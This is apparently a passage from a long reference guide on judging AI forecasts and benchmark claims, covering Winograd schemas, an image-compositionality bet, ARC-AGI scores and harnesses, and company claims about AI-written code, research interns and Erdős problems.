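The Manifold trader and the question's creator disagreed about whether a result met the criterion. People can also agree that a machine passed a test but disagree about whether the test was any good. Critics may be right that the test never measured what it was meant to, as most people sensibly concluded about chess after Deep Blue. But they may be saying so only because a machine passed, which is the AI effect.

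Four questions help a judge to tell these apart. They are this reference's own, not an established test.

- Did anyone state the extra demand before the machine passed?
- Does the reason for the demand point to a flaw that other people can check?
- Does the flaw predict failures on fresh items, and do those failures occur?
- Does the critic admit that the original forecast lost?

Searle and Block do well on the first question because they published their doubts about the Turing test decades before a machine did well on it. A demand first made after a machine succeeds can still be fair if the critic has good answers to the other questions.

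A flaw is checkable if somebody could look for it and fail to find it, such as "thirty of the 100 articles were in the training data." The objection that "it only matched patterns" is checkable only if the critic explains how a machine that did more than match patterns would behave differently.

If a machine passed because of a flaw in the test, it should do worse on new items without the flaw. gus1365199 makes a similar point in *Summits and Goalposts*, using the work of the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune there. Earlier astronomers who thought that everything circled the Earth had kept adding small circles to the planets' paths, which accounted for past observations but predicted nothing new. A critic of an AI test can likewise either predict what the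 machine will fail at next or only explain away what it has done.

The Finnish sceptic from the first example asked for poetry only after the machine had passed 94 of 100 newspaper articles. He said newspaper prose is formulaic, which can be checked. If the machine had passed 49 of the 50 most formulaic articles and 45 of the other 50, formulas would explain little of its success. Whatever the check showed, he should still have admitted that he lost the bet.

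### Winograd schemas

Around 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed an alternative to the Turing test that uses Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. In his best-known example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large, or because "it" is too small. A reader knows at once that "it" is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second.

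The test-taker must say what the pronoun refers to in one sentence chosen at random from each pair. Guessing scores 50% on average, and so does a trick such as always choosing the nearest noun, because it gets only one sentence of each pair right. People score about 95%. Levesque also ruled out sentences that a program could solve from word associations, such as one in which a racing car is going "fast".

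*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes what success on the test was supposed to show. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who co-wrote the paper, had developed the test with Levesque. The test's creators argued that a system that solved it would have a reasonable amount of common sense, would be able to reason with it, and could also behave intelligently in roughly Turing's sense. Like Hofstadter's statement about chess, these are requirement claims.

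Machines did badly at first. The best of six systems scored 58% on a preliminary set of pronoun questions in the only contest, held in 2016. A system reached 57.1% on the main collection in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). Vid Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another team reached 90.1% that November.

The successful programs were language models. Researchers first trained them on huge amounts of ordinary text, then fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on sentences much like those in the test. The test's creators had imagined a machine that worked out who would be grateful to whom, or what fits inside what. Kocijan and colleagues say it was a mistake to assume that a machine must use common sense because people do. Dreyfus had made the same kind of mistake about chess.

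Critics found several flaws in the test. One group identified 37 of the 273 standard sentences that word associations could solve. In one of them, a fallen tree has crashed through a roof, and somebody has to get "it" repaired or removed. People repair roofs more often than trees. But this flaw can't explain the scores. A program that got all 37 right and guessed the other 236 would average

$$\frac{37 + 0.5 \times 236}{273} \approx 57\%$$

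which is far below 90.1%.

Elazar and colleagues gave a fuller explanation in 2021, blaming lax scoring, leftover clues in the sentences, and knowledge leaked from the training data. When they corrected for these, the models' scores fell significantly. Kocijan and colleagues add that this work covered models fine-tuned for the task, not later ones that succeed without fine-tuning.

Some people raised doubts long before any machine did well. In February 2011 Hofstadter warned Davis by email that clever engineers would find tricks for this one kind of sentence without getting any closer to understanding language. He seems to have learned from being wrong about chess. That April another researcher, Ed Hovy, said that a smart graduate student could probably solve the challenge. Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance. In 2013 Charles Ortiz and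 others suggested that machines should also have to explain their answers.

These critics can fairly say that the result vindicated them. The test's designers had decided against requiring explanations because they saw no clear way to mark them, so Davis and Morgenstern can't claim to have wanted explanations all along, and they don't. They and their co-authors concede that both claims about what success would show "turned out to be false", though they could have argued that 90.1% was not the score "close to 100%" that they had required for human-level ability, or that people do a little better.

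Their evidence that the models lacked common sense is less complete. They accept that language models would probably solve new Winograd schemas on unfamiliar subjects, but they predict failures on other tasks, such as answering open questions about a long document. They also report that models which chose the right noun often couldn't choose the right explanation. That was reasonable evidence about systems up to about 2022, but a claim that a 2026 model lacks common sense needs new tests.

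Written explanations are harder to mark, and Kocijan and colleagues admit that they would probably now be writing about that difficulty if the designers had required explanations.

### The bet on five pictures

In June 2022 the image generator DALL-E 2 could draw astronauts, foxes and lipstick, but often put the lipstick on the astronaut when the user wanted it on the fox. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality, the ability to combine parts correctly into a whole. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expected ordinary progress to fix this soon. Vitor, one of his readers, replied that truly solving it seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a general AI, and they bet $100.

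Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best available image model five prompts and generate ten pictures for each:

- in stained glass, a woman in a library, and on her shoulder a raven that has a key in its mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
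- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- as pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was "correct in every particular". The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

Three months later, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander declared that he had won. He judged that Google's Imagen had succeeded on the cat, the llama and the basketball pictures. Imagen refused to draw people, so he had asked for robots instead, and he accepted one robot as a farmer partly because it wore a little hat.

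Many readers objected, and the data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten of its raters to judge the pictures. Nine accepted the best cat picture. They split five to five on whether the llama had a bell on its tail. None thought any robot looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked orange to them. The company concluded that Imagen had clearly satisfied only one prompt. Alexander withdrew his claim.

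The readers who objected were not moving the goalposts, because the terms already required every detail to be correct. Alexander had loosened the criterion, apparently in good faith, by giving Imagen the benefit of the doubt, and the scores over the three years varied depending on who did the scoring.

| Date | Model | Who scored it | Prompts met |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 of 5 |
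| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI's raters | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI's team | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing that he had won | 5 of 5 |

The January 2024 verdict upset some forecasters. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community prediction of 90%, and the question resolved no. Its criterion was whether a model would win "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction", so forecasters had to predict his judgement as well as the quality of the pictures. Chen ran Surge AI, and his team had already marked strictly in 2022.

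Alexander couldn't reach Chen to confirm the December 2024 pictures, so he waited for the deadline instead of declaring victory. The final result was clear enough that the choice of judge hardly mattered. Gwern called the last basketball red only after allowing for a yellow tint over the whole picture, but the other four prompts would have been enough to win.

Vitor conceded the bet but, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, objected that Alexander had changed the terms slightly to suit the models, claimed victory, retracted the claim and then claimed victory again, all without consulting him. Alexander called his own conduct "bad behavior" and apologised. His victory post had said that "we agreed" to let robots stand in for people, which is hard to reconcile with Vitor's complaint that he was not consulted. The change did not affect the result, because ChatGPT drew people.

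### Marcus's objection to the bet

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a co-author of the paper on Winograd schemas, accepted the result but not Alexander's conclusion. Alexander had described the bet as being about whether AI would "master image compositionality". Marcus replied in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that passing five known prompts is not mastery. The prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and companies can train a model on many variations of a known problem.

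He gave new examples of failure. He asked GPT-4o, which made the winning pictures, for five characters on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. In one picture the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel. He also reported failures at labelling the parts of objects.

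Alexander had already admitted that GPT-4o failed on a very hard prompt, which asked for a fox wearing lipstick, holding a basketball and reading a newspaper with a particular headline, with a raven on its shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. In Astral Codex Ten, he suggested that it had lost track of the details, as a person might after hearing such a list once. In response to the concern about contamination, he said that GPT-4o also succeeded on new prompts about as difficult as the original five.

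Marcus's own tests support Alexander on contamination. Marcus reported that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. That prompt is similar to the five in the bet, so the model didn't need to have memorised those five to succeed. The prompts it failed were harder, with several characters in a given order, most of them with a specific unusual feature. Those failures show that GPT-4o had not mastered compositionality, but they don't show that its success in the bet was an illusion.

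The criterion was also lenient about reliability. Suppose that a model gets any one picture right only a tenth of the time, and that its attempts are independent. Its chance of producing at least one correct picture in ten is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

and its chance of doing so for at least three of the five prompts is about 77%. An unreliable model could therefore win. But Alexander reported that GPT-4o got all five pictures right at the first attempt, and the unreliable model would do that once in 100,000 tries.

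Marcus's objection is fair. In June 2022 he had told Alexander that the general problem mattered, not particular prompts. He named flaws that others could check, found failures on new items and agreed that Alexander had won. The evidence weakens his suspicion about the training data but supports his point about mastery.

He also predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He had found half a dozen in less than an hour, which would be a reasonable definition of "easy". His examples come from mid-2025, so they can't show what the image models of 2026 can draw. A fair check would use new prompts of the same kind, since his have been public for more than a year.

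### Three versions of ARC-AGI

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a set of visual puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns a new skill rather than how many skills it already has. He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which has released two harder versions.

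| Version | What the solver does | Scores at or near the start | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infers a rule from a few examples | GPT-3: 0% (2020) | OpenAI's o3: 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, with more steps of reasoning | Single digits for the best public systems | 24% for the winning entry in the 2025 competition, and near human level for leading models after about a year |
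| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Plays unfamiliar games without instructions | 0.50% for the best model | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it (September 2026) |

After each success, ARC Prize has said that the result doesn't amount to AGI and has moved on to harder tasks. That looks like moving the goalposts, so it is a good case to test with the four questions.

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet wrote that the first version of ARC-AGI was "not an acid test for AGI" and that he and his colleagues had said so dozens of times that year. He said ARC-AGI-2 had been in preparation since 2022, two years before o3's result. By December 2024 the foundation had also begun work on the third version. If those dates are right, ARC Prize didn't invent either test in response to o3.

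Chollet also made a prediction that could have failed. He said early tests suggested that o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with a great deal of computing power. When the new version came out, ARC Prize (2025) reported single-digit scores for public reasoning systems, while at least two people had solved each task. The designers had aimed to make the puzzles hard for AI, which explains part of the failure. But the result showed that o3's success on the first version had not carried over to other puzzles that people could solve.

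The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that some later scores were inflated. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that companies can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them, so that the model needs little ability to adapt during the test. It cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used the correct ARC colour for each number in a grid although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This shows that the model knew the format well, but not how much of its score came from such training.

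ARC Prize's view of what a score means is also lopsided. Willison quotes Chollet's statement of January 2025 that failing the test shows "a near-total inability to adapt", while passing says "rather little" about how close a system is to human intelligence. Whether someone can consistently hold both views depends on how likely they thought a pass was. Let p be their probability, before the test, that a machine has human-like general ability, and q their probability that it will pass. If s and f are their probabilities of general ability after a pass and after a failure, then

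$$p = qs + (1 - q)f$$

Suppose p is 10%, and a failure would lower it to 2%. Someone who gave the machine a 20% chance of passing must raise their estimate to 42% after a pass, while someone who gave it a 90% chance only has to raise it to about 11%. So a person can consistently treat a failure as strong evidence and a pass as weak evidence only if they expected a pass. Anyone who treated the scores of under 1% in March 2026 as strong evidence that AGI was far off, and did not expect them to rise soon, should have changed their mind a lot by September.

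### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of games on a grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. A player's score for a level depends on how many actions they take, compared with a human baseline. If the baseline is h actions and the AI takes a actions, it scores

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a limit slightly above 1. An AI that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1%, and one that takes 20 scores 25%. A low score can therefore mean that a model finished some levels slowly.

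The human comparison also needs care, because the foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that the average person scores 100%. In July 2026 OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

That estimate appeared in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), a complaint about the harness, the software that controls what a model can see, remember and use during a test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the official test. OpenAI found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the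 dropped moves with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize had explained in March why it wanted a plain harness. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers hadn't seen. With one harness, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that such harnesses measure the ingenuity of the people who build them, and decided not to use any for its official leaderboard.

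OpenAI's settings were different in kind because they are general features it also uses in ChatGPT and its coding tool, and they contain nothing about these games. The company had an interest in a higher score and complained only after a low one, but it named a flaw that others could check, and ARC Prize checked it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the foundation's September 2026 tests of OpenAI's new model on private games, using both ARC Prize's standard harness and the "Provider Adapter". The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations.

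| Amount of reasoning | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI was right that the standard harness had held its models back. Astra scored higher in the adapter with no extra reasoning than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. ARC Prize kept the standard harness because it tests every company's model under the same conditions, but now publishes both scores with labels. This is a fair way to change a test because anyone can still find the score under the old rules.

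TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW admits its own launch coverage did the same. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement in a few months.

A forecast would also resolve differently under each harness. Suppose someone had predicted in April 2026 that a model would score 90% on the official leaderboard by the end of September. The official rules in April allowed no added harness, so on a strict reading the forecast failed, with a score of 62.7%. A lenient judge could accept the 99.9% score, because the rule was meant to exclude software designed for these games.

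Other claims are weaker. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 99.95% with that SDK, compared with 30.16% officially. The post mentions 25 games, the size of the public set. ARC Prize does not put public-set scores on its official leaderboard, and it has shown that a program that only replays human moves can score 100% on those games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) also separates such runs from the competition, which uses hidden games and gives each entry one graphics processor and nine hours offline.

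ARC Prize had defined beating the test as matching human efficiency on new games, averaged over all the private ones. In the adapter, with maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and the foundation wrote that Astra "clears this bar". It also admitted that it had expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI. A strict judge might still wait for results on the second, more closely guarded set of private games, since the published scores cover only the first.

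### When the new versions will end

In December 2024, Chollet gave a stopping rule for ARC Prize's tests. He wrote that AGI will be here when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. Without a stopping rule, ARC Prize could keep releasing new tests and always say that AGI had not arrived. According to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), the foundation had begun a fourth version by March 2026, planned a fifth, and would continue until it ran out of gaps between people and AI to test.

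The rule is better than none because it refers to ordinary people, which excludes tasks only experts can do. But nobody can prove that qualifying tasks are impossible to create. A designer who finds none may not have searched hard enough, and a long enough search may turn up something trivial. The foundation has not said after how many failed attempts it would stop.

A judge can still measure how long each version lasts before AI systems do well on it. By gus1365199's estimate, the first version lasted about five years and the second about a year. The third lasted just over five months if the adapter counts. If each new test takes designers more effort to make and lasts less time, the gap they are looking for is probably shrinking.

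The foundation's plans may also break its own rule. After Astra's result, it said it was exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the AI systems that come after it. Ordinary people can't easily do the second. If a future version of the test requires it, an AI that fails would fall short of expert AI researchers, but it would not be failing at something easy for regular people. ARC Prize would then have to say that it had changed its definition of the gap, or accept that, by Chollet's rule, failing the test no longer counts as evidence against AGI.

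## Checking a forecaster's own claim of success

ARC Prize tests machines that other organisations build, but AI companies often forecast what their own systems will do, measure those systems, and announce that the forecast came true. They may well be right, since they see their systems before anyone else does. But a company already knows its results when it makes the announcement, so it can choose the interpretation of the forecast that fits them, and outsiders usually can't repeat the measurement.

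A judge can compare the claim with the original forecast on four points:

- Scope: whose work did the forecast cover, and whose does the claim cover?
- Unit of measurement: what did the forecast count, and does the claim count the same thing?
- Date: did the result come before the deadline?
- Who measured: did they stand to gain from the answer, and can anyone else check it?

Forecasters can change the scope or unit of a prediction while repeating the same number, which makes the looser claim easy to miss. The same checks apply to Kurzweil's marking of his own predictions and to a company that declares AGI.

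### Ninety per cent of the code

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he thought the world was three to six months from the point where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

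The deadline is clear, since six months ended on 10 September 2025, but the scope is not. Amodei named no company, and he was answering a question about jobs, which suggests he meant the work of programmers in general. People at the time understood him that way. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, reported the forecast as "90% of all the code produced". The same article quoted IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who expected 20–30%. His disagreement makes little sense if Amodei meant only one company's code.

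Amodei didn't define the unit either. "The code" could mean lines, finished programs or the effort that goes into them. Lines are the most natural reading, but someone still has to decide which lines count.

In October 2025, seven months after making the forecast, Amodei told Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic. Amodei replied that this was true "on many teams", though not uniformly. His claim had narrowed from code in general to code at Anthropic and some of its partners, and then to code on many of Anthropic's teams. Many journalists reported only that AI was writing 90% of Anthropic's code.

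Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined the exchange in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* He granted Amodei the narrower scope, Anthropic's own code, and used merged lines as the unit. These are lines that engineers add to a shared code base, which colleagues might use or the company might release. He estimated that AI wrote about 50% of them and that only a minority of teams had reached 90%.

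Amodei's answer to Benioff fits that estimate better than it might seem to. Suppose that a company has ten teams that merge equal amounts of code. AI writes 90% of it on three teams and 33% on the other seven. The share for the whole company is

$$0.3 \times 90 + 0.7 \times 33 \approx 50\%$$

so a high figure on several teams is compatible with a much lower one overall.

Greenblatt also considered counting all useful code, including scripts that somebody runs once and throws away. He thought the AI share of that code was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, but hard to measure. He didn't think most people would read the forecast that way. His own figures rest partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders couldn't check them any more than they could check Amodei's.

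Greenblatt expected the forecast, on his preferred reading, to come true between December 2025 and June 2026, nine to fifteen months after Amodei made it. He also estimated how the miss should affect their forecasting records. He took Amodei to have given a 65% chance of success within six months, which leaves 35% for a miss, and guessed that he would have earned a little over one bit. On the scale Christiano proposed for the Olympiad bet, that corresponds to a forecast of a little over 70% for the miss.

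Greenblatt had predicted that Amodei would be wrong, but by his own account he hadn't written down probabilities. Hindsight bias affects critics too, so a judge can credit him with the right answer but can't give him a precise score.

### What Anthropic measured later

Anthropic's public figures rose over the following months. In January 2026 Fortune (2026) reported a spokesperson's estimate of 70–90% for the whole company and about 90% for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave a more precise number. As of May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code launched in February 2025.

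A footnote explains why Anthropic's leaders had been quoting 90% or more. Their estimates included scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers only lines merged into production. Greenblatt had identified the same difference eight months earlier.

Anthropic calls the lower figure conservative, partly because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines. Some of the remaining lines also came from ordinary software that generates code automatically, so no person typed those either. This could matter to a strict judge. As an invented example, suppose that Claude wrote 81 of every 100 merged lines and ordinary software generated another 10. Without the generated lines, Claude's share is

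$$\frac{81}{100 - 10} = 90\%$$

Anthropic may therefore have reached 90% of merged lines by May 2026, depending on a choice that nobody discussed in March 2025. Even then, May 2026 was eight months after the deadline.

The forecast does worse when its scope is wider. Fortune cited a study published in *Science* in January 2026, which found that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions by American programmers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The study covered only one programming language and must have used data from before January, but the share would have had to roughly triple to reach 90%.

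| Whose code | What counts | AI's share | Had AI reached 90% by 10 September 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American programmers on GitHub | Python functions | About 29%, in a study published in January 2026 | Almost certainly not |
| Anthropic | Merged lines | About 50% in October 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | No |
| Anthropic | All useful code, including scripts run once | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% in October 2025 | Possibly |
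| A minority of Anthropic's teams | Merged lines | About 90% in October 2025 | Possibly |

Listeners in March 2025 would not have taken the forecast to mean a few teams at one company, so a judge who accepts the last row lets Amodei choose the scope after seeing the result. The third row's unit is easier to defend, but the row still narrows the scope from programming in general to programming at Anthropic.

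### The best case for Amodei

Some critics judged a forecast that Amodei never made. In early 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that people had thought he was predicting the loss of 90% of software engineers' jobs. The 2025 transcript supports him, since he said there that programmers would still need to specify what a program should do and make design decisions, and that AI would make them more productive while this lasted. Anyone who calls the forecast wrong because companies still employ programmers is judging it by a different criterion.

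Amodei also told Patel that the share of lines written by AI was a "very weak criterion". He put several milestones further along the scale: AI writing all the lines, then AI doing 90% of an engineer's whole job, including testing and writing memos, and later a 90% fall in demand for engineers. Greenblatt agreed that lines of code are a poor measure. He guessed that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

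The measure is weak partly because AI adds code that nobody would otherwise have written. Suppose a team writes 100 lines a day by hand and, after adopting AI, keeps doing so while the AI adds 900 lines of tests and small tools. AI now writes 90% of the code, although the people write as much as before. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) made this point a year after the forecast, and acknowledged that AI might well be writing 90% or more of all new lines by then. The post had no data, and the six-month deadline had passed half a year earlier, but this was a real concession from a sceptic who had saved the forecast expecting to laugh at it.

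Someone who heard Amodei in March 2025 and expected rapid change at AI companies would have been far better prepared than someone who expected none. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code rose from almost nothing to over 80% in about fifteen months. Amodei deserves credit for foreseeing that, and he would have kept that credit if he had said in October 2025 that AI wrote about half the merged lines and that he now expected 90% the following year.

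Instead he told Patel that the forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic. He also said he had made it "eight or nine months ago", though it was about eleven months old. This was probably a slip of memory, but counting six months from the later date would move the deadline to November or December 2025, so a judge should use the date of the forecast's transcript.

Amodei's twelve-month statement needs no verdict, because he said that AI "may" be writing essentially all code by March 2026, and that isn't wrong just because it didn't happen. Greenblatt noted that people often leave out the "may". For example, according to a photo caption in Fore's article, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing all code within a year. It would be unfair to count the caption's version against him, or to credit him if it had come true.

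### OpenAI's research intern

Amodei's forecast included a number, but OpenAI's goal of an automated research intern had only a date, so the argument is about what the goal's wording meant.

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a livestream that it was "plausible" that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. He expected a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports that he also warned, "We may totally fail at this goal".

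OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented the same plan and said more about it in interviews the following spring. On 6 September 2026 the company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements", and gave a definition. The table follows the description from the first announcement to the last. Its middle rows draw on The Decoder, Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026), and the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, which quoted Pachocki.

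| Date | Source of the description | What the intern would do | What people would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Altman | Assist with research at an intern's level | Not stated |
| October 2025 | Pachocki's roadmap, as The Decoder reported it | Significantly accelerate human research | Not stated |
| March 2026 | Heaven's article | Take on a small number of specific research problems "by itself" | Set the problem |
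| March 2026 | Pachocki, as Hvylya quoted him | Do tasks that would take a person a few days | Delegate the task |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Direct the work |

OpenAI's restriction to well-defined tasks predates September. Months earlier, in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki had said that an intern differs from a full researcher in how long it can work on its own and how specific its task has to be. He gave the example of trying one particular idea for improving a model, and did not expect a system that year to respond usefully to an instruction such as "Go solve alignment". The task length also stayed at a few days from March to September.

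The description of the human's role did change. "Under human direction" could mean that a person chooses a task and leaves the system to it, which is what delegating means. It could also mean that a person keeps stepping in, which is hard to reconcile with "by itself". The phrase "by itself" was Heaven's, so it doesn't bind OpenAI as Altman's or Pachocki's words would. But Pachocki himself had said that working independently was part of the difference between an intern and a full researcher.

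OpenAI reported that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. These tasks take a person at most one working day, well short of a few days. The share also covers only successful tasks, so the system completed fewer than half of all tasks of this length without help, whatever its success rate. For example, at a hypothetical success rate of 60%, it would have completed fewer than 30% of them alone.

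The sample may make the system look more capable than it is, because OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. It is easier to tell whether somebody has fixed a bug than whether they have explored an idea well, so the exclusions probably removed some of the more open-ended research. The definition is also lenient. It requires the system to be able to do some tasks lasting a few days, but sets no minimum success rate, so a system that succeeded at one in ten would arguably qualify.

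OpenAI's other figures mostly measure how much its researchers use AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on a computer. By mid-August 2026 the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. For every workday of human labour, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays, or about 25 hours. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures the amount of work researchers hand to agents, not the number of researchers agents could replace. The running time also includes hours agents spend on approaches that fail.

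The figures also don't show whether the roadmap's aim of significantly accelerating research was met. OpenAI says its findings fit a broad impression among staff that agents are meaningfully speeding up their work, but it also says overall progress probably won't keep pace with these measures.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and published its own grade. The objection is fair, and OpenAI partly answered it by describing its methods, calling its measurements preliminary and publishing the unflattering figure on interventions. OpenAI's motives are also mixed. It gains from looking successful, but Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that Pachocki published a post at about the same time that warned of the dangers of faster progress and called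 for mandatory safety rules. Evidence of fast progress could support his argument as well as appeal to investors.

The best argument for OpenAI is that the word "intern" already implies supervision, since human interns also need help and work on tasks that somebody else has defined. A useful comparison would be how often a good human intern needs help with a task of the same length. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. This is only an employee's informal opinion, but he has seen both kinds of assistant at work.

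On a lenient reading of Altman's words, an "intern-level AI research assistant" is a tool that helps researchers with limited tasks, and OpenAI met its goal by announcing one in the month it had named. On a strict reading, the system must complete tasks lasting several days without human intervention, and OpenAI hasn't shown that its system can. It may still have succeeded, because a system can need frequent help overall and still finish some long tasks alone.

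The vagueness matters less if people keep a record of how the next goal was worded. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Pachocki described the AI researcher planned for March 2028 as a tool that could take on larger projects autonomously, from forming hypotheses to running experiments and writing up the results. If OpenAI announces in 2028 that it has built this tool while its staff still choose the hypotheses, it will have loosened that description.

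### Erdős problems that were already solved

Another claim from October 2025 failed because it used the wrong unit of measurement. Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved mathematical problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website that marks each one as open or solved. Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others.

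Bloom replied that this misrepresented what had happened. When his site lists a problem as open, it means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves it. GPT-5 had found such papers, which he had missed. Weil deleted his post, and Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, clarified that the model had found only solutions already in the literature.

In Weil's announcement, "found solutions" could mean either proving a result or locating someone else's proof. But "previously unsolved" allows only the first meaning, so Bloom wasn't tightening the standard when he objected. The correct count of newly solved problems was zero. GPT-5's search was still useful, since an old proof can go unnoticed in a paper that uses different terms, but a successful literature search doesn't support a forecast that AI would solve open problems in mathematics.

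The episode also shows why anyone counting solved problems should treat the count as provisional. A mathematician can confirm that a proof is correct, but nobody can be certain that no earlier proof exists. If one turns up, the problem should come off the list of new solutions, though the model's proof may still be good evidence of its ability if it didn't copy the old one. A judge would also want to know how many problems the model attempted, because seven solutions is a 70% success rate from ten attempts but only 1% from 700.

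## Judging claims of artificial general intelligence, and fixing criteria before the event

Bloom could correct the claim about the Erdős problems because mathematicians agree on what counts as solving one, but people don't agree on what counts as AGI. In 2026 two of the industry's best-known executives said it had arrived, and experts who had seen the same test results disagreed.

### Jensen Huang's declarations

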